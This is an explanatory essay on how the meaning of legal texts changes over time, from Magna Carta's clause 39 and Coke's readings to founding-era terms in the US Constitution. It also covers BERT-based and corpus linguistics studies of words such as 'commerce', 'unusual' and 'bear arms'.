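Lawyers have read clause 39 of Magna Carta in several different ways over eight centuries, though most of its Latin wording has stayed the same. King John of England granted the charter to rebel barons in June 1215. In clause 39 he promised not to arrest, imprison, outlaw, exile or otherwise ruin any free man, "disseise" him (take his land), or "go against" or "send against" him, except *per legale judicium parium suorum vel per legem terrae*, "by the lawful judgment of his peers or by the law of the land".

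John persuaded the pope to annul the charter that August. After John's death the government of his son, Henry III, reissued it with changes, and the 1225 version became the first item in the English statute book. Edward I confirmed it in 1297. In these versions the clause is part of chapter 29, together with a promise not to sell, deny or delay justice. The later text also protects a free man's "liberties" and "free customs", words that do not appear in the 1215 clause.

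### What the barons meant

*Liber homo* meant a man of free status. Villeins, a large part of the population, were peasants whom the law treated as unfree. They owed labor to a lord, and the king's courts would not protect their land against him. Clause 39 did not protect them either. Another clause did limit the fines a court could impose on a villein, so that he kept his means of farming.

The barons were protecting others as well as themselves, however. The Magna Carta Project, a group of historians who publish a commentary on the charter, describes many cases in which John and his predecessors took land from minor landowners without a court's judgment. Robert Belet of Surrey reportedly lost all his land because Henry II, John's father, was angry with him over a sparrowhawk.

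In a traditional court, the "judgment of his peers" came from the suitors, local landowners who had to attend because of the land they held. They were a free man's peers in that they were of similar rank. They first decided how the parties should prove the truth, then gave a second judgment once the proof had succeeded or failed. The proof might be the sworn finding of twelve neighbors, an early form of jury, or it might be an ordeal or trial by battle. Present-day readers, however, often take "judgment of his peers" to mean trial by jury, and Liberty Fund's *Under Magna Carta the King cannot imprison a freeman without being convicted* introduces the clause as a source of that idea.

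People at the time distinguished an inquest's finding from a court's judgment. In 1206 Alan of Beadlum, a minor Yorkshire landowner, offered King John a riding horse for a promise that he would not lose his land on an inquest's finding without a judgment of the king's court. Still, the Magna Carta Project notes that jury verdicts were already becoming more like a judgment of peers, so the later reading had some basis.

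The word *vel* usually means "or" but can mean "and". If it means "or" here, the king could apparently act against a man without the judgment of his peers, as long as he followed the law of the land in some other way. The historian William McKechnie's translation, which Liberty Fund reprints, allows both readings with "or [and]". The Magna Carta Project finds no reasonable doubt that "or" is right, because a French translation made at the time uses the French word for "or" here and a different word for "and" throughout. The project also thinks the choice mattered less then than it seems to now, because judgment and proof were parts of a single process.

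*Lex terrae*, the law of the land, is harder to define. A barrister's account published by Falcon Chambers argues that it did not mean due process, which is fair, since clause 39 names no procedures. John himself distinguished law from his own wishes, which casts doubt on the account's other claim, that he probably thought anything he did was lawful because he was the source of law. In 1213 he ordered an inquiry into whether Geoffrey de Lucy had lost a manor "by our will or by the judgment of our court". The Magna Carta Project shows that this contrast between law and will was common at the time, and that clause 39 was directed against the king's will.

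The promise not to "go against" or "send against" a free man concerned direct action by the king, including armed force. In 1213 John led troops north against uncooperative barons, and the archbishop of Canterbury followed him and insisted that he get a court's judgment first. A month before he granted the charter, John offered not to go upon his opponents "by force or in arms" without law or judgment.

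### New statutes and a quiet period

Parliament made the first major changes to the clause by passing new text rather than reinterpreting the old. Garnett (2018), in *Sir Edward Coke's resurrection of Magna Carta*, counts six statutes between 1328 and 1368 that expanded the charter and adapted it to fourteenth-century conditions.

*Statute the Fifth* (1351) gave "the law of the land" a more definite content. Parliament recited the charter's promise and then forbade arrests based only on a petition or suggestion to the king or his council. An arrest now required a formal accusation by "good and lawful People" of the neighborhood, or an original writ, the written order that began a case at common law. In *Liberty of Subject* (1354), Parliament replaced the charter's "free man" with "no Man of what Estate or Condition that he be". Nobody was to lose land, liberty or life without "being brought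 in Answer by due Process of the Law".

On their face these words included villeins. In 1354 "due process" meant the proper steps for bringing someone before a court to answer a charge. The phrase is broader in modern American law, where judges have also used it to review the content of legislation. By 1368 Parliament was treating due process as a long-established requirement. The text in New Zealand Legislation's *Observance of Due Process of Law Statute 1368* requires it "according to the old law of the land".

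Lawyers then made little practical use of the charter for about two centuries. Law lecturers still discussed it, but Garnett describes how they mostly used a chapter to introduce a legal puzzle and soon left it behind. Baker (2017), in *The Reinvention of Magna Carta 1216-1616*, dates the revival to the 1580s. Robert Snagge, a Puritan barrister and member of Parliament, lectured on new uses for chapter 29 in 1581, and eight reported cases cited it in 1587. *Magna Carta in 16th Century English Legal Thought* dates the charter's return to importance slightly later, to the 1590s. If Baker's date is right, the revival began before Edward Coke, who usually gets the credit for it, had held high office.

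### Coke's method

Edward Coke was attorney general under Elizabeth I and James I, then a chief justice until James dismissed him in 1616. In a private memorandum of 1604, he connected chapter 29 with habeas corpus, a writ that orders a jailer to bring a prisoner to court and state the reason for the detention. The king's court had first used the writ to take custody of prisoners from other royal officers. Coke made it a way for subjects to challenge imprisonment at the king's command, which gave chapter 29 the remedy it had lacked. Garnett believes he was the first lawyer to do this.

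Coke's fullest treatment is the *Second Part of the Institutes* (1642), a commentary on the charter and later statutes. He begins his commentary on chapter 29 by promising to give its "genuine sense" first and then explain how Parliament, law books and precedents had interpreted it. A historian would want this distinction, but Coke did not keep to it. His "genuine sense" already explains the law of the land as "the due course, and processe of Law" and judgment of peers as the "verdict of his equals".

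Coke supports his reading of "the law of the land" with a statute of 1363, more than a century later than the charter of 1225. He could do this because he believed that chapter 29 had only declared the old law of England. If that law had never changed, the statute and the charter stated the same rule, and he could use either to explain the other.

His treatment of "liberties" shows how far this could go. Coke gives the word three meanings: the laws of the realm, the freedoms of English subjects, and privileges that people held from the king, such as a right to the goods of convicted felons. To illustrate the second, he cites a ruling against the Merchant Tailors' company, which had ordered its members to have half their cloth finished by fellow members. The court struck down the order because every subject was free to choose who finished his cloth. He also discusses a royal grant of the sole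 right to make playing cards, which took away the freedom of anyone who could lawfully have made them before. Chapter 29 forbids taking away liberties contrary to the law of the land, so Coke concludes that "all monopolies are against this great Charter".

In the thirteenth century, "liberties" very often had the third meaning, special privileges. John's charters to towns and monasteries granted "liberties" in this sense, and *Magna Carta* (1297) confirms to London "all the old Liberties and Customs" of the city. A royal grant of the sole right to make cards would have been a liberty of this kind, so a lawyer of 1225 might have used chapter 29 to defend the monopolist against losing his grant. Coke chose the sense that suited his case, but he had some support in the text, because the charter also calls its own promises to all free men "liberties".

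Coke needed a different argument for *liber homo*. He wrote that chapter 29 extends to villeins because they are "free against all men, saving against their Lord". On this view, freedom is a relation between two people rather than a rank. A villein could sue anyone except his lord, so in a dispute with the king he counted as a free man, unless the king was his lord. Coke also wrote that *homo* covers both sexes. A fifteenth-century statute on the trial of noblewomen named duchesses, countesses and baronesses but left out marchionesses and viscountesses, whom Coke included anyway.

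The argument about villeins made little practical difference by then, because villeinage had almost died out in England. Even in its old sense, "free man" covered nearly every man in the country. The term applied to more people, just as "the President" applies to different people over time, and this would have happened even if Coke had never written. In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*, the historian Justin Champion traces how later generations extended the category further, first to men with enough property and eventually to women.

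"Peers" also came to cover more people. Coke divided the country into lords and commoners and treated everyone within each group as equals, so a knight and a yeoman farmer were each other's peers. The suitors of 1215 were much closer in rank to the people they judged.

### The Petition of Right

In 1627 Charles I imprisoned several men who had refused to lend him money that Parliament had not approved. Five knights among them sought habeas corpus, and their lawyers argued from chapter 29. The jailers gave no reason for the detention except the king's special command, and the judges left the knights in prison. The question was now whether the king's command, with no stated charge, could be "the law of the land".

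When Parliament met in 1628, Charles offered to confirm Magna Carta and the six statutes if his opponents asked for no new restrictions. Sir Benjamin Rudyerd urged the House of Commons to accept, saying he would be glad to see "that good, old decrepit Law of Magna Charta" walking about again. But Charles would have conceded little by confirming the old words, because he and his opponents disagreed about what those words required.

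Coke pressed instead for a document that would settle the matter. *The Petition of Right* recites chapter 29 and the statute of 1354, then complains that the king's officers had held people without showing any cause. Charles reluctantly assented to it on June 7, 1628. Coke had already drafted his commentary on imprisonment, and he added a note that the Petition "hath made an end of this question, if any were".

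The commentary was still in manuscript when Charles ordered his officials to prevent its publication. In 1634, while Coke lay dying, the king's agents searched his study and took the manuscript. The Commons voted to publish it in 1641, on the day that the earl of Strafford, one of Charles's chief ministers, was executed.

### Myth or argument

In 1904 the legal scholar Edward Jenks published the article "The Myth of Magna Carta". According to McKechnie's summary in *Magna Carta* (1905), Jenks thought that the barons had acted selfishly, that their charter had been a "stumbling block" to progress, and that Coke was largely to blame for later misreadings. McKechnie also tried to separate what the clauses had meant in 1215 from what later lawyers found in them. Lord Sumption, then a judge of the UK Supreme Court, took a similar view in a 2015 speech published by the court. He argued that Coke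 saw no point in understanding how the writers of old legal texts thought, because he assumed they thought as he did.

Other historians put more weight on what happened between 1215 and 1600. Faith Thompson's 1948 study traced the charter's use from 1300 to 1629, and J. C. Holt argued that reinterpretation had been part of its history from early on. In Baker's account of the 1580s, Coke was the most effective of several lawyers reinterpreting chapter 29. Garnett stresses Coke's political purpose. Coke wanted the common law courts to restrain other royal tribunals, and later wanted Parliament to restrain the king.

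The skeptics are right about Coke's history. Garnett notes that he relied on the *Mirror of Justices*, a late medieval book that purported to describe English law in the time of King Arthur. But some of his legal conclusions did not depend on that history. A statute had required due process since 1354, regardless of what the barons had meant in 1215, and a lawyer in 1628 was entitled to rely on that statute.

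Coke could recognize when a word's meaning had changed. Commenting on another chapter of the charter, he warns that "constable" means the keeper of a castle, not the local peace officer his readers knew, and cites medieval law books to prove it. He could have taken the same care over what "liberties" usually meant in 1225, so ignorance of old meanings does not explain much of his reading either. He read the word as an advocate, although he may have sincerely believed that the law had always been on his side.

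The clearest example of a lost meaning is the promise not to "go against" or "send against" a free man. In 1215 these phrases referred to armed force. Coke took the first to mean trials in the Court of King's Bench and the second to mean trials before other judges. He probably misunderstood the phrases rather than deliberately dropping their older meaning, since a ban on sending soldiers against subjects would have helped his cause.

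Semantic change therefore explains only a small part of the difference between 1215 and 1628. Parliament made the largest change to "the law of the land" by passing statutes, and the decline of villeinage did most to widen who counted as a "free man". Lawyers' arguments produced much of the rest.

### A reader from 1215 in 1628

If the judges of 1628 had consulted an interpreter who knew the Latin and French of 1215 perfectly and nothing later, it would probably have sided with the prisoners on the central question. It could have reached Coke's conclusion without his invented history, because the five knights were free men and John's contemporaries understood "law" as the opposite of the king's mere will. However, many people in 1215 also accepted that a king could punish open defiance without a trial, and Charles might have called a refusal to lend him money defiance.

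It would also have recovered the ban on armed force and rejected the claim about monopolies. Neither the crown nor the crown's opponents could have distorted its reading.

An interpreter with its language frozen in 1215 would have been of little use in other respects. It would have had no information about habeas corpus, so it could not have told the judges how to free anyone. It would have listed the ordeal among the ordinary methods of proof, although the Church forbade priests to take part in ordeals five months after John granted the charter. It would have excluded any remaining villeins from the charter's protection unless someone also gave it the statute of 1354.

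New legislation could fill most of these gaps. Parliament had extended the protection beyond free men in 1354, and in 1624 it declared most monopolies void by statute, which made Coke's argument about "liberties" unnecessary. But a statute needed the king's assent, and Charles was trying to avoid any new restriction on his power. A generous reading of the old words attracted his opponents because a fixed reading would have left them dependent on the man they wanted to restrain.

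Chapter 29 is still law in England and Wales, along with the chapters on the liberties of the Church and of London and part of the closing chapter. The statute of 1354 and the Petition of Right also remain law. New Zealand Legislation's *Magna Carta 1297* lists chapter 29 as in force in New Zealand. Until 1967, centuries after villeinage had ended, Parliament kept the chapter that protected a villein's means of farming. The official English version of chapter 29 still uses a traditional translation, which turns the king's promise not to send anyone against a free man into a promise not to "condemn him".

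## Words in the US Constitution that have changed since 1787

Article IV of the Constitution requires the United States to protect each state against invasion and, when the state's legislature asks, "against domestic Violence". In the founding era, this phrase meant an uprising within a state. Lee and Phillips (2019), in *Data-Driven Originalism*, give the example of a legislature that declares an epidemic of domestic violence, meaning assaults within families, and asks the president for troops. They expect that a court would laugh at the request because of the phrase's founding-era meaning, though a reader who knew only present-day English would see nothing wrong with the request.

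An old dictionary might not correct a reader who gives *domestic violence* its modern meaning. English speakers have used *domestic* for household matters since the early 1600s and *violence* for harmful force since the early 1300s, so someone who looked up the two words separately in 1787 could have combined them into the modern meaning.

Lee and Phillips therefore read the phrase in context, using the Corpus of Founding Era American English and a collection of later American writing. They classed nearly all of the 77 uses from 1760 to 1979 as references to insurrection, and none as clear references to family abuse. Of 194 uses from 1980 to 2009, 96% referred to family abuse and one to insurrection.

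The founding-era evidence is thin, since the collection contains fewer than 100 uses of "domestic violence" and only a handful come from documents older than the Constitution. Words that often appear near the phrase in that period include "convened", "application" and "legislature", which are all in the Article IV clause, so many of the writers were probably quoting or paraphrasing it. The clause itself is still good evidence, because it mentions domestic violence alongside invasion and has a legislature ask for help.

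### Measuring every term at once

*Meaning Variation and Data Quality in the Corpus of Founding Era American English* (Card, 2025) measures how much the meaning of each term in the original Constitution and the Bill of Rights has changed. It compares American texts from 1760 to 1800 with fiction, journalism and academic writing from 1990 to 2017.

For each term, Card took up to 4,000 passages from each period and replaced the term with a blank. BERT, a language model that uses the words on both sides of a blank, then predicted the missing word. BERT's original training text was mostly contemporary, so Card first trained it further on both collections. This extra training raised the share of passages in which the hidden word was among BERT's top ten predictions from 60% to 65% for modern passages and from 40% to 60% for founding-era ones.

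Card kept the ten most likely substitutes for each passage, leaving out very common words such as "the", and added them up for each period. For *quartered*, the founding-era list begins with "stationed" and "posted", while the modern list begins with "sliced" and "chopped".

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such lists are. Let P(w) be the share of the founding-era substitutes that are the word w, let Q(w) be its share of the modern ones, and let M(w) be the average of the two. Then

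JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂ [Q(w) / M(w)]

Each sum runs over all the substitutes, and a word with a share of zero adds nothing. The result is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.

As a toy example, suppose that the substitutes for *quartered* were "lodged" and "posted" in the founding era and "lodged" and "sliced" in modern usage, with each word making up half of its period's substitutes. In the average of the two distributions, "lodged" has a share of ½ and the other two have ¼ each. "Lodged" adds nothing to either sum, because its share equals the average and log₂ 1 is 0. "Posted" adds ½ × log₂ 2 = ½ to the first sum, and "sliced" adds the same to the second. The divergence is the mean of the two sums, ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.5.

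These terms had the highest scores in Card's real data:

| Term | Score | Founding-era substitutes | Modern substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| captures | 0.91 | prizes, seizures | reflects, shows |
| domestic violence | 0.91 | invasion, insurrection | abuse, rape |
| marque | 0.90 | truce, commission | porte, salle, junta |
| capitation | 0.90 | direct, poll, land | medicare, payment, insurance |
| quartered | 0.86 | stationed, posted | sliced, chopped |
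| affirmation | 0.86 | oath, certificate | expression, recognition |

A word can score high without gaining a new sense. The Constitution uses *captures* as a noun for seized ships and goods, but modern writers mostly use it as a verb. Congress can grant "Letters of Marque", which license private ships to attack an enemy's shipping. The modern substitutes for *marque* all complete the names of American towns that begin with "La", so the modern passages were apparently about La Marque, Texas. *Natural born*, which the Constitution uses in its qualifications for president, scored 0.85. Its modern substitutes include "serial", "cop" and "psycho", probably because of the film *Natural Born Killers*.

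A careful reader would misunderstand few of these terms. The Third Amendment limits when soldiers may be "quartered in any house", and the context makes clear that "quartered" means lodged. "Affirmation" is easier to misread, because the Constitution uses it for a solemn promise made instead of an oath, and the word now usually suggests approval or encouragement.

The mean score across all constitutional terms was 0.62. When Card compared founding-era legal texts with popular ones, mainly books, pamphlets and a newspaper, the mean was 0.45, so legal and popular writing of the time differed less from each other than founding-era writing differs from ours. A score of 0.62 does not mean that 62% of the words changed meaning. Some of the score is probably noise, especially for rare words, and Card did not run a control with texts shuffled between periods, like the one that cast doubt on the earlier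 laws of semantic change.

Card compared constitutional terms with a large random sample of other words, adjusting for word frequency. The constitutional terms scored 0.033 higher for semantic change than equally common words, a small but statistically significant difference. One likely reason is the Constitution's subject matter. Many of the terms that changed most had military meanings, including *captures*, *quartered*, *training* and *arsenals*, and war and militias have changed a great deal.

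Numbers and words for time were the most stable, with 19 of the 20 lowest scores. This fits how slowly number words are replaced across language families. A reader can safely give "thirty five Years", the minimum age for a president, its modern meaning.

Some terms had different dominant senses in legal and popular writing. *Tender*, for example, mostly meant "kind" or "soft" in popular texts but concerned payment in legal texts, as it does in the Constitution. Of the 40 terms that differed most, 26 leaned toward the legal sense in the Constitution and 12 were unclear. The other two, *aid* and *fix*, leaned toward the popular sense only because of scanning errors. Printers of the period used a long *s* that looks like an *f*, so the scanning software apparently read "six" as "fix", and BERT's substitutes for it included "three" and "four". These results weakly support McGinnis and Rappaport's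 view that the Constitution is written in the language of the law.

The data have other faults. In one large group of legal documents, the scanning software turned "shall" into "thall" almost 30,000 times. Some files have the wrong date because they collect laws from many years, and others include notes by modern editors, which Card could not be sure of removing completely. The method also finds only one dominant sense per period, so it could miss a less common sense that the drafters intended. It can't settle fine distinctions either, such as whether someone "carries" a gun by driving with it in the car. When Card repeated the analysis with word vectors, the new scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the original ones, and "domestic violence" dropped out of the top fifteen.

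### Commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate "Commerce" with other countries, between states and with Native American tribes. Lawyers disagree about how much the word covered in 1787, even though its meaning seems to have hardly changed.

*Jack Balkin's Interaction Theory of "Commerce"* (Barnett, 2012) argues that "commerce" in the Constitution meant the trade or transportation of things or persons and excluded manufacturing and agriculture. Balkin, another constitutional scholar, reads it as "intercourse", an older word for dealings between people. His reading includes trade as well as travel and communication unrelated to business, which makes it easier to explain why Congress can regulate immigration. Barnett objects that Balkin reaches this result by replacing "commerce" with "intercourse", then "intercourse" with "interaction", and then "interaction" with "affecting".

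In an earlier survey, Barnett found only the narrow sense of "commerce", meaning trade, in the records of the Constitutional Convention, the ratification debates and the *Federalist Papers*. Since politicians may have used the word differently from everyone else, Lee and Phillips sampled three wider groups of founding-era texts. The trade sense accounted for 46% of uses in books and pamphlets, 74% in the founders' papers and 62% in legal documents. The broader sense, meaning intercourse, appeared only in the books and pamphlets, where it accounted for 4% of uses. They could not confidently classify most of the remaining uses.

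They also looked at how people used "commerce" in lists. "Agriculture, commerce, and" began 49 lists of three, and 31 of them ended with "manufactures". If "commerce" had included all economic activity, the other two words would have been redundant.

This evidence favors Barnett, but the counts are weaker support than they appear. Trade is one kind of intercourse, and Lee and Phillips acknowledge that the senses overlap. If "commerce" meant intercourse in general and people mostly wrote about the commercial kind, the texts would still be full of passages about trade. The clause might also use a less common sense. In a reply to Balkin listed in a Georgetown Law bibliography, Robert Natelson and David Kopel grant that a social sense of the word existed but argue that the clause uses the mercantile one. They and Balkin therefore disagree mainly about which of two existing senses fits the context,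 which can't be settled by consulting a dictionary.

Judges have extended Congress's power without settling what "commerce" means. Since the New Deal of the 1930s, the Supreme Court has let Congress regulate an activity if Congress could rationally conclude that the activity, added up nationwide, "substantially affects" interstate commerce. *ObamaCare and the Original Meaning of the Commerce Clause* criticizes this test as so deferential that it gives Congress almost unlimited power. Congress can regulate farming under the test, even though farming is not commerce on Barnett's reading.

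In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), Justice Thomas argued that the Court had departed from the original understanding of the Commerce Clause. He cited founding-era dictionaries that defined commerce as buying, selling and bartering, along with transport for those purposes. He also quoted Alexander Hamilton's assurance that the federal government would not supervise agriculture. Lee and Phillips point out that the quotation from Hamilton is a different kind of argument. Hamilton was predicting how the clause would apply, and he could have understood its words perfectly and still been wrong about that.

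### Cruel and unusual punishments

The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Most people now take "unusual" to mean uncommon. The legal scholar John Stinneford argues that it was a technical legal term for practices that departed from "long usage" (abstract reprinted in Legal History Blog, *Stinneford on The Original Meaning of "Unusual"*, 2007). Lawyers of the period thought a custom that had lasted for generations was probably just, and they distrusted harsh innovations.

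The two readings of "unusual" differ most for punishments that are new but common. If every state adopted a cruel new method of execution in the same year, it would no longer be unusual in the modern sense, but it would still be contrary to long usage. Conversely, a traditional punishment that judges seldom impose is rare but not new.

The phrase "cruel and unusual punishments" comes from the English Bill of Rights of 1689. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause*, Stinneford supports his reading with the case of Titus Oates, a clergyman whose lies about a Catholic plot had sent innocent people to their deaths. A court convicted Oates of perjury and sentenced him to two severe floggings, a large fine, life imprisonment and four appearances in the pillory every year. Members of Parliament objected that there was "no precedent to warrant" such punishments. Flogging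 and the pillory were common at the time, so the complaint makes more sense if "unusual" meant unprecedented for the crime. A century later, Abraham Holmes warned the Massachusetts ratifying convention that Congress might invent "cruel and unheard-of punishments" (Stinneford 2019, *Experimental Punishments*).

Evidence from the drafting of the amendment is much thinner. Ryan (2024) finds very little discussion of the clause's meaning or scope in the debates, although its supporters indicated that it would bar torture. Two members of the First Congress, Samuel Livermore and William Smith, complained that the clause was indefinite, and nobody addressed their complaint. Both were fluent in the English of 1789, so even a model with a perfect command of that English might be unable to give the clause a definite meaning.

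Even if Stinneford is right about what "unusual" meant, the set of unusual punishments changes over time. The First Congress authorized the death penalty for counterfeiting, but governments stopped using it for that crime long ago, so it may now be unusual. Imprisonment was a new form of punishment in the founding era and has since become traditional. Stinneford compares this to the ship of the Argonauts, which remained the same ship as its crew replaced the boards one by one. A model frozen in 1791 might apply the correct meaning of "unusual" and still give the wrong answer about whether the death penalty for counterfeiting is unusual today.

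For decades after 1958, the Supreme Court asked whether a punishment violated "evolving standards of decency", a test that does not depend on what "unusual" meant in 1791. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), it turned to the clause's original and historical understanding, and the majority cited Stinneford's article on "unusual", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Bucklew Doesn't Say*. The Court has not explained how to reconcile its older decisions with this approach.

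### Subject to the jurisdiction thereof

The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 grants citizenship to everyone born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In January 2025 President Trump issued an order denying citizenship to many children whose parents were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, on the ground that these children were not subject to US jurisdiction. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Trump v. Barbara* on June 30, 2026.

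Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, began with the English common law, which made nearly every child born in the king's territory his subject. He then argued that the words of the clause lead to the same result. An 1865 edition of Webster's defined jurisdiction as the "power of governing or legislating". Roberts relied on *Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812) to determine the extent of that power. In that case, Chief Justice Marshall explained that a nation's jurisdiction covers nearly everyone within its territory, including foreigners who visit for "business or caprice". The main exception was foreign ministers. Since the United States governs the children covered by the order, Roberts concluded that they are citizens at birth.

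Roberts wrote that "jurisdiction" has the same meaning today as in 1868, so the case did not depend on semantic change in that word. Much of the argument concerned "allegiance", which does not appear in the clause. According to Roberts, the government and the main dissent accepted that the clause built on a common law rule that based citizenship on allegiance. The government argued that a child had the required allegiance only if its parents had their permanent home, or domicile, in the United States. Roberts replied that sources from 1776 to 1868 treated birth under a government's protection as enough, and that scholars proposed the domicile theory only in the 1880s.

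The majority also had to apply the old rule to parents whom the government could deport. Roberts found a parallel in English law, which had ordered Roma people to leave the country, under threat of imprisonment or death, but still counted their children born there as the king's subjects.

Historical sources did not lead the justices to agree, however. The National Constitution Center's *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement* explains that the justices split 5–4 on the constitutional question, although many people describe the decision as 6–3. Justice Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful but did not join the majority's reading of the amendment.

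### Sense, application or doctrine

The Constitution lets the government take private property for "public use" if it pays the owner. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that a broad public purpose was enough, while Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the government or the public must actually use the property. Lee and Phillips found Thomas's sense in between 42% and 54% of founding-era uses of the phrase, depending on the type of text, and the broader sense in at most 8%. They could not confidently classify most of the rest. The doctrine has moved away from the clause's original meaning if Thomas is right, but not if the clause used the less common, broader sense.

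Most of the disputed terms raise the same difficulty. To say which kind of change occurred, a lawyer must first know the original sense, which is often what the dispute is about:

| Words | A plausible classification | How someone could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "domestic Violence" | Changed sense | Lawyers hardly dispute it |
| "commerce" | Changed doctrine, if it meant trade | If it meant intercourse, modern law may largely be a new application |
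| "unusual" | Changed sense, if it meant "contrary to long usage" | If it already meant "rare" in 1791, the sense is the same |
| "subject to the jurisdiction thereof" | Same sense, applied to new groups of parents | The government claimed that the original meaning excluded these children |
| "public use" | Changed doctrine, if it required actual use | The broader sense also existed in the founding era |

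The evidence does not always settle what a term meant. Lee and Phillips could not confidently classify 69% to 88% of the founding-era uses of "natural born", and they declined to say which meaning the Constitution most likely used.

As with "twenty dollars", the classification depends on how broadly one defines the sense. In the Constitution, a "Capitation" is a tax on each person, while in modern health care, capitation is a fixed payment to a doctor for each patient. The health care use is a new application of the same sense if the word means "a charge per head", but a second sense if it means "a tax per head".

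These choices now affect ordinary cases more directly. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a gun law must be consistent with the nation's "historical tradition" of firearm regulation, but it did not say how many old laws make a tradition or how far back judges should look. According to Duke Today's *A Word Lover's Guide to Our Founding Documents* (2026), the law professors Joseph Blocher and Brandon Garrett found that courts can now reach different results on the same law.

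## Recovering an old meaning from large collections of old texts

In corpus linguistics, a researcher gathers passages in which writers of a period used a disputed word or phrase, sorts them by sense, and uses the pattern to argue how readers of a legal text would have understood it. Lee and Phillips used this method to count founding-era uses of "domestic violence" and "commerce".

Judges have turned to dictionaries more often than to large collections of old texts. James Phillips and Stephen Mouritsen, two lawyers who promote corpus methods, describe several problems with dictionaries in The Federalist Society's *Corpus Linguistics in Legal Interpretation*. One person usually compiled a founding-era dictionary, often copying from earlier ones and recording how people ought to use a word. Many of the examples came from Shakespeare or the King James Bible, which were well over a century old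 by then. Dictionaries also tend to leave out phrases, so someone who looks up "cut" and "mustard" will not learn what "cut the mustard" means.

"Bear arms" in the Second Amendment is a phrase of this kind. At least five sets of researchers have counted its uses, so it is a good case for following the method from start to finish.

### Framing the question

The Second Amendment calls "a well regulated Militia" necessary to the security of a free state and protects "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In 1976 the District of Columbia made it a crime to possess a handgun. Dick Heller, a special policeman who needed a gun for his job, wanted to keep one at home, but the city refused to register it. The Supreme Court ruled for him 5–4 in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008).

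Justice Scalia, for the majority, wrote that "bear arms" naturally meant carrying weapons in case of a confrontation. He accepted that the phrase could also be a military idiom, but thought it unmistakably had that meaning only when followed by "against". Justice Stevens replied in dissent that the phrase was a familiar idiom for military service.

Before counting uses, a researcher has to turn this dispute into senses that a reader can tell apart, and a poor choice of senses can spoil the result. Alison LaCroix and Jason Merchant of the University of Chicago sorted 181 uses from Google Books into "collective" and "individual" senses and recorded whether the subject was plural. They classed 64% as collective with a plural subject. One example was "Slaves were not permitted to bear arms", although that ban applied to each enslaved person separately. Phillips and Blackman (2021), in *Corpus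 Linguistics and Heller*, object that the scheme would seem to count a right of "bearing arms for defence, or for killing game" as collective.

The researcher must also decide whose usage counts. Scalia appealed both to "the voters" and to "ordinary citizens", but Phillips and Blackman point out that these were different groups. Women, for example, could vote only in New Jersey. Lawyers are a third possible group, since the Constitution contains technical terms that most citizens would not have known.

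### The corpus

Brigham Young University assembled the Corpus of Founding Era American English to help settle disputes like this one. It contains 126,394 texts and over 136 million words (Hashimoto, 2023, *Corpus of Founding Era American English*). The texts date from 1760 to 1799.

Three collections supply more than 90% of the Corpus of Founding Era American English. Evans Early American Imprints contains books, pamphlets and sermons, Founders Online contains the papers of leading politicians, and HeinOnline contains statutes, cases and legal treatises. In the 2018 version that Phillips and Blackman searched, each collection had between 44 and 54 million words, but Founders Online had 115,281 files, mostly letters, while HeinOnline had only 351. Anyone who picked files at random would read almost nothing but politicians' correspondence, so researchers sample individual uses of a word.

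The corpus also changes over time, so a later search may return different results. Drakeman (2020), in *Is Corpus Linguistics Better than Flipping a Coin?*, notes that one update added nearly 25,000 texts while corrections lowered the total word count by five million. These changes are separate from the scanning errors and wrong dates that Card found.

### Searching and sampling

The simplest search is for the exact words. Baron (2019), in *Corpus Evidence Illuminates the Meaning of Bear Arms*, found about 310 instances of "bear arms" this way. Phillips and Blackman searched for any form of the verb, such as "bore" or "bearing", within six words of "arms" and found 718. The difference was proportionally much larger for "keep arms", with 10 results from the exact phrase and 237 from the wider search.

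A wide search also picks up irrelevant uses, such as someone keeping her arms above her head. Phillips and Blackman discarded 198 of the 237 "keep arms" results as irrelevant, duplicates or quotations of the Second Amendment. Using the amendment as evidence of its own meaning would be circular.

Similar legal texts are harder to deal with. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 declared a right to bear arms "for the defence of themselves and the state". Baron treated this as ambiguous at best, while the people who sorted the uses for Phillips and Blackman marked it as both military and individual. Neal Goldfarb, who writes about language and law, left such provisions out of his Language Log study, *Corpora and the Second Amendment*, because he thought there was nothing to learn from the very phrase in dispute. Phillips and Blackman reply that other statements of a right to bear arms may be the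 most relevant evidence.

For "bear arms" they drew a random sample of 100 uses, half from legal texts and half from the books and pamphlets, out of roughly 600 distinct ones. If n is the sample size, N the number of uses available and p the share with a given sense, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] × √[(N − n)/(N − 1)]

With p = 0.5, the worst case, this comes to 9 percentage points, the figure they report. With p = 0.9, close to what they found, it is about 5 points. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for whether the surviving texts are typical of the period.

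### Sorting the uses

A search program shows each use of a word on its own line with some of the surrounding text, and a coder reads the line and assigns the use a sense. Phillips and Blackman had law students do the coding separately, and the students knew the categories but not what the researchers expected. Baron, Goldfarb and Josh Jones, who wrote a student note on *Heller*, apparently did their own coding, which makes it easier for a researcher's expectations to influence the count. But Goldfarb published his data, so others can check his decisions.

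For all their differences in method, three of the four studies got very similar results:

| Study | Relevant uses | Military sense | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron | About 900 | All but 7 | Ambiguous or not military |
| Goldfarb | 531 | About 95% | 26 uses that could mean carrying weapons |
| Jones | 224 | 66% | 21% literal carrying, 13% unclear |
| Phillips and Blackman | 100 | 89% and 93% (two coders) | Mostly individual, or both |

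The two coders in the last study agreed on 93% of the lines. That is less impressive than it looks, because two people who put nearly everything in one category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

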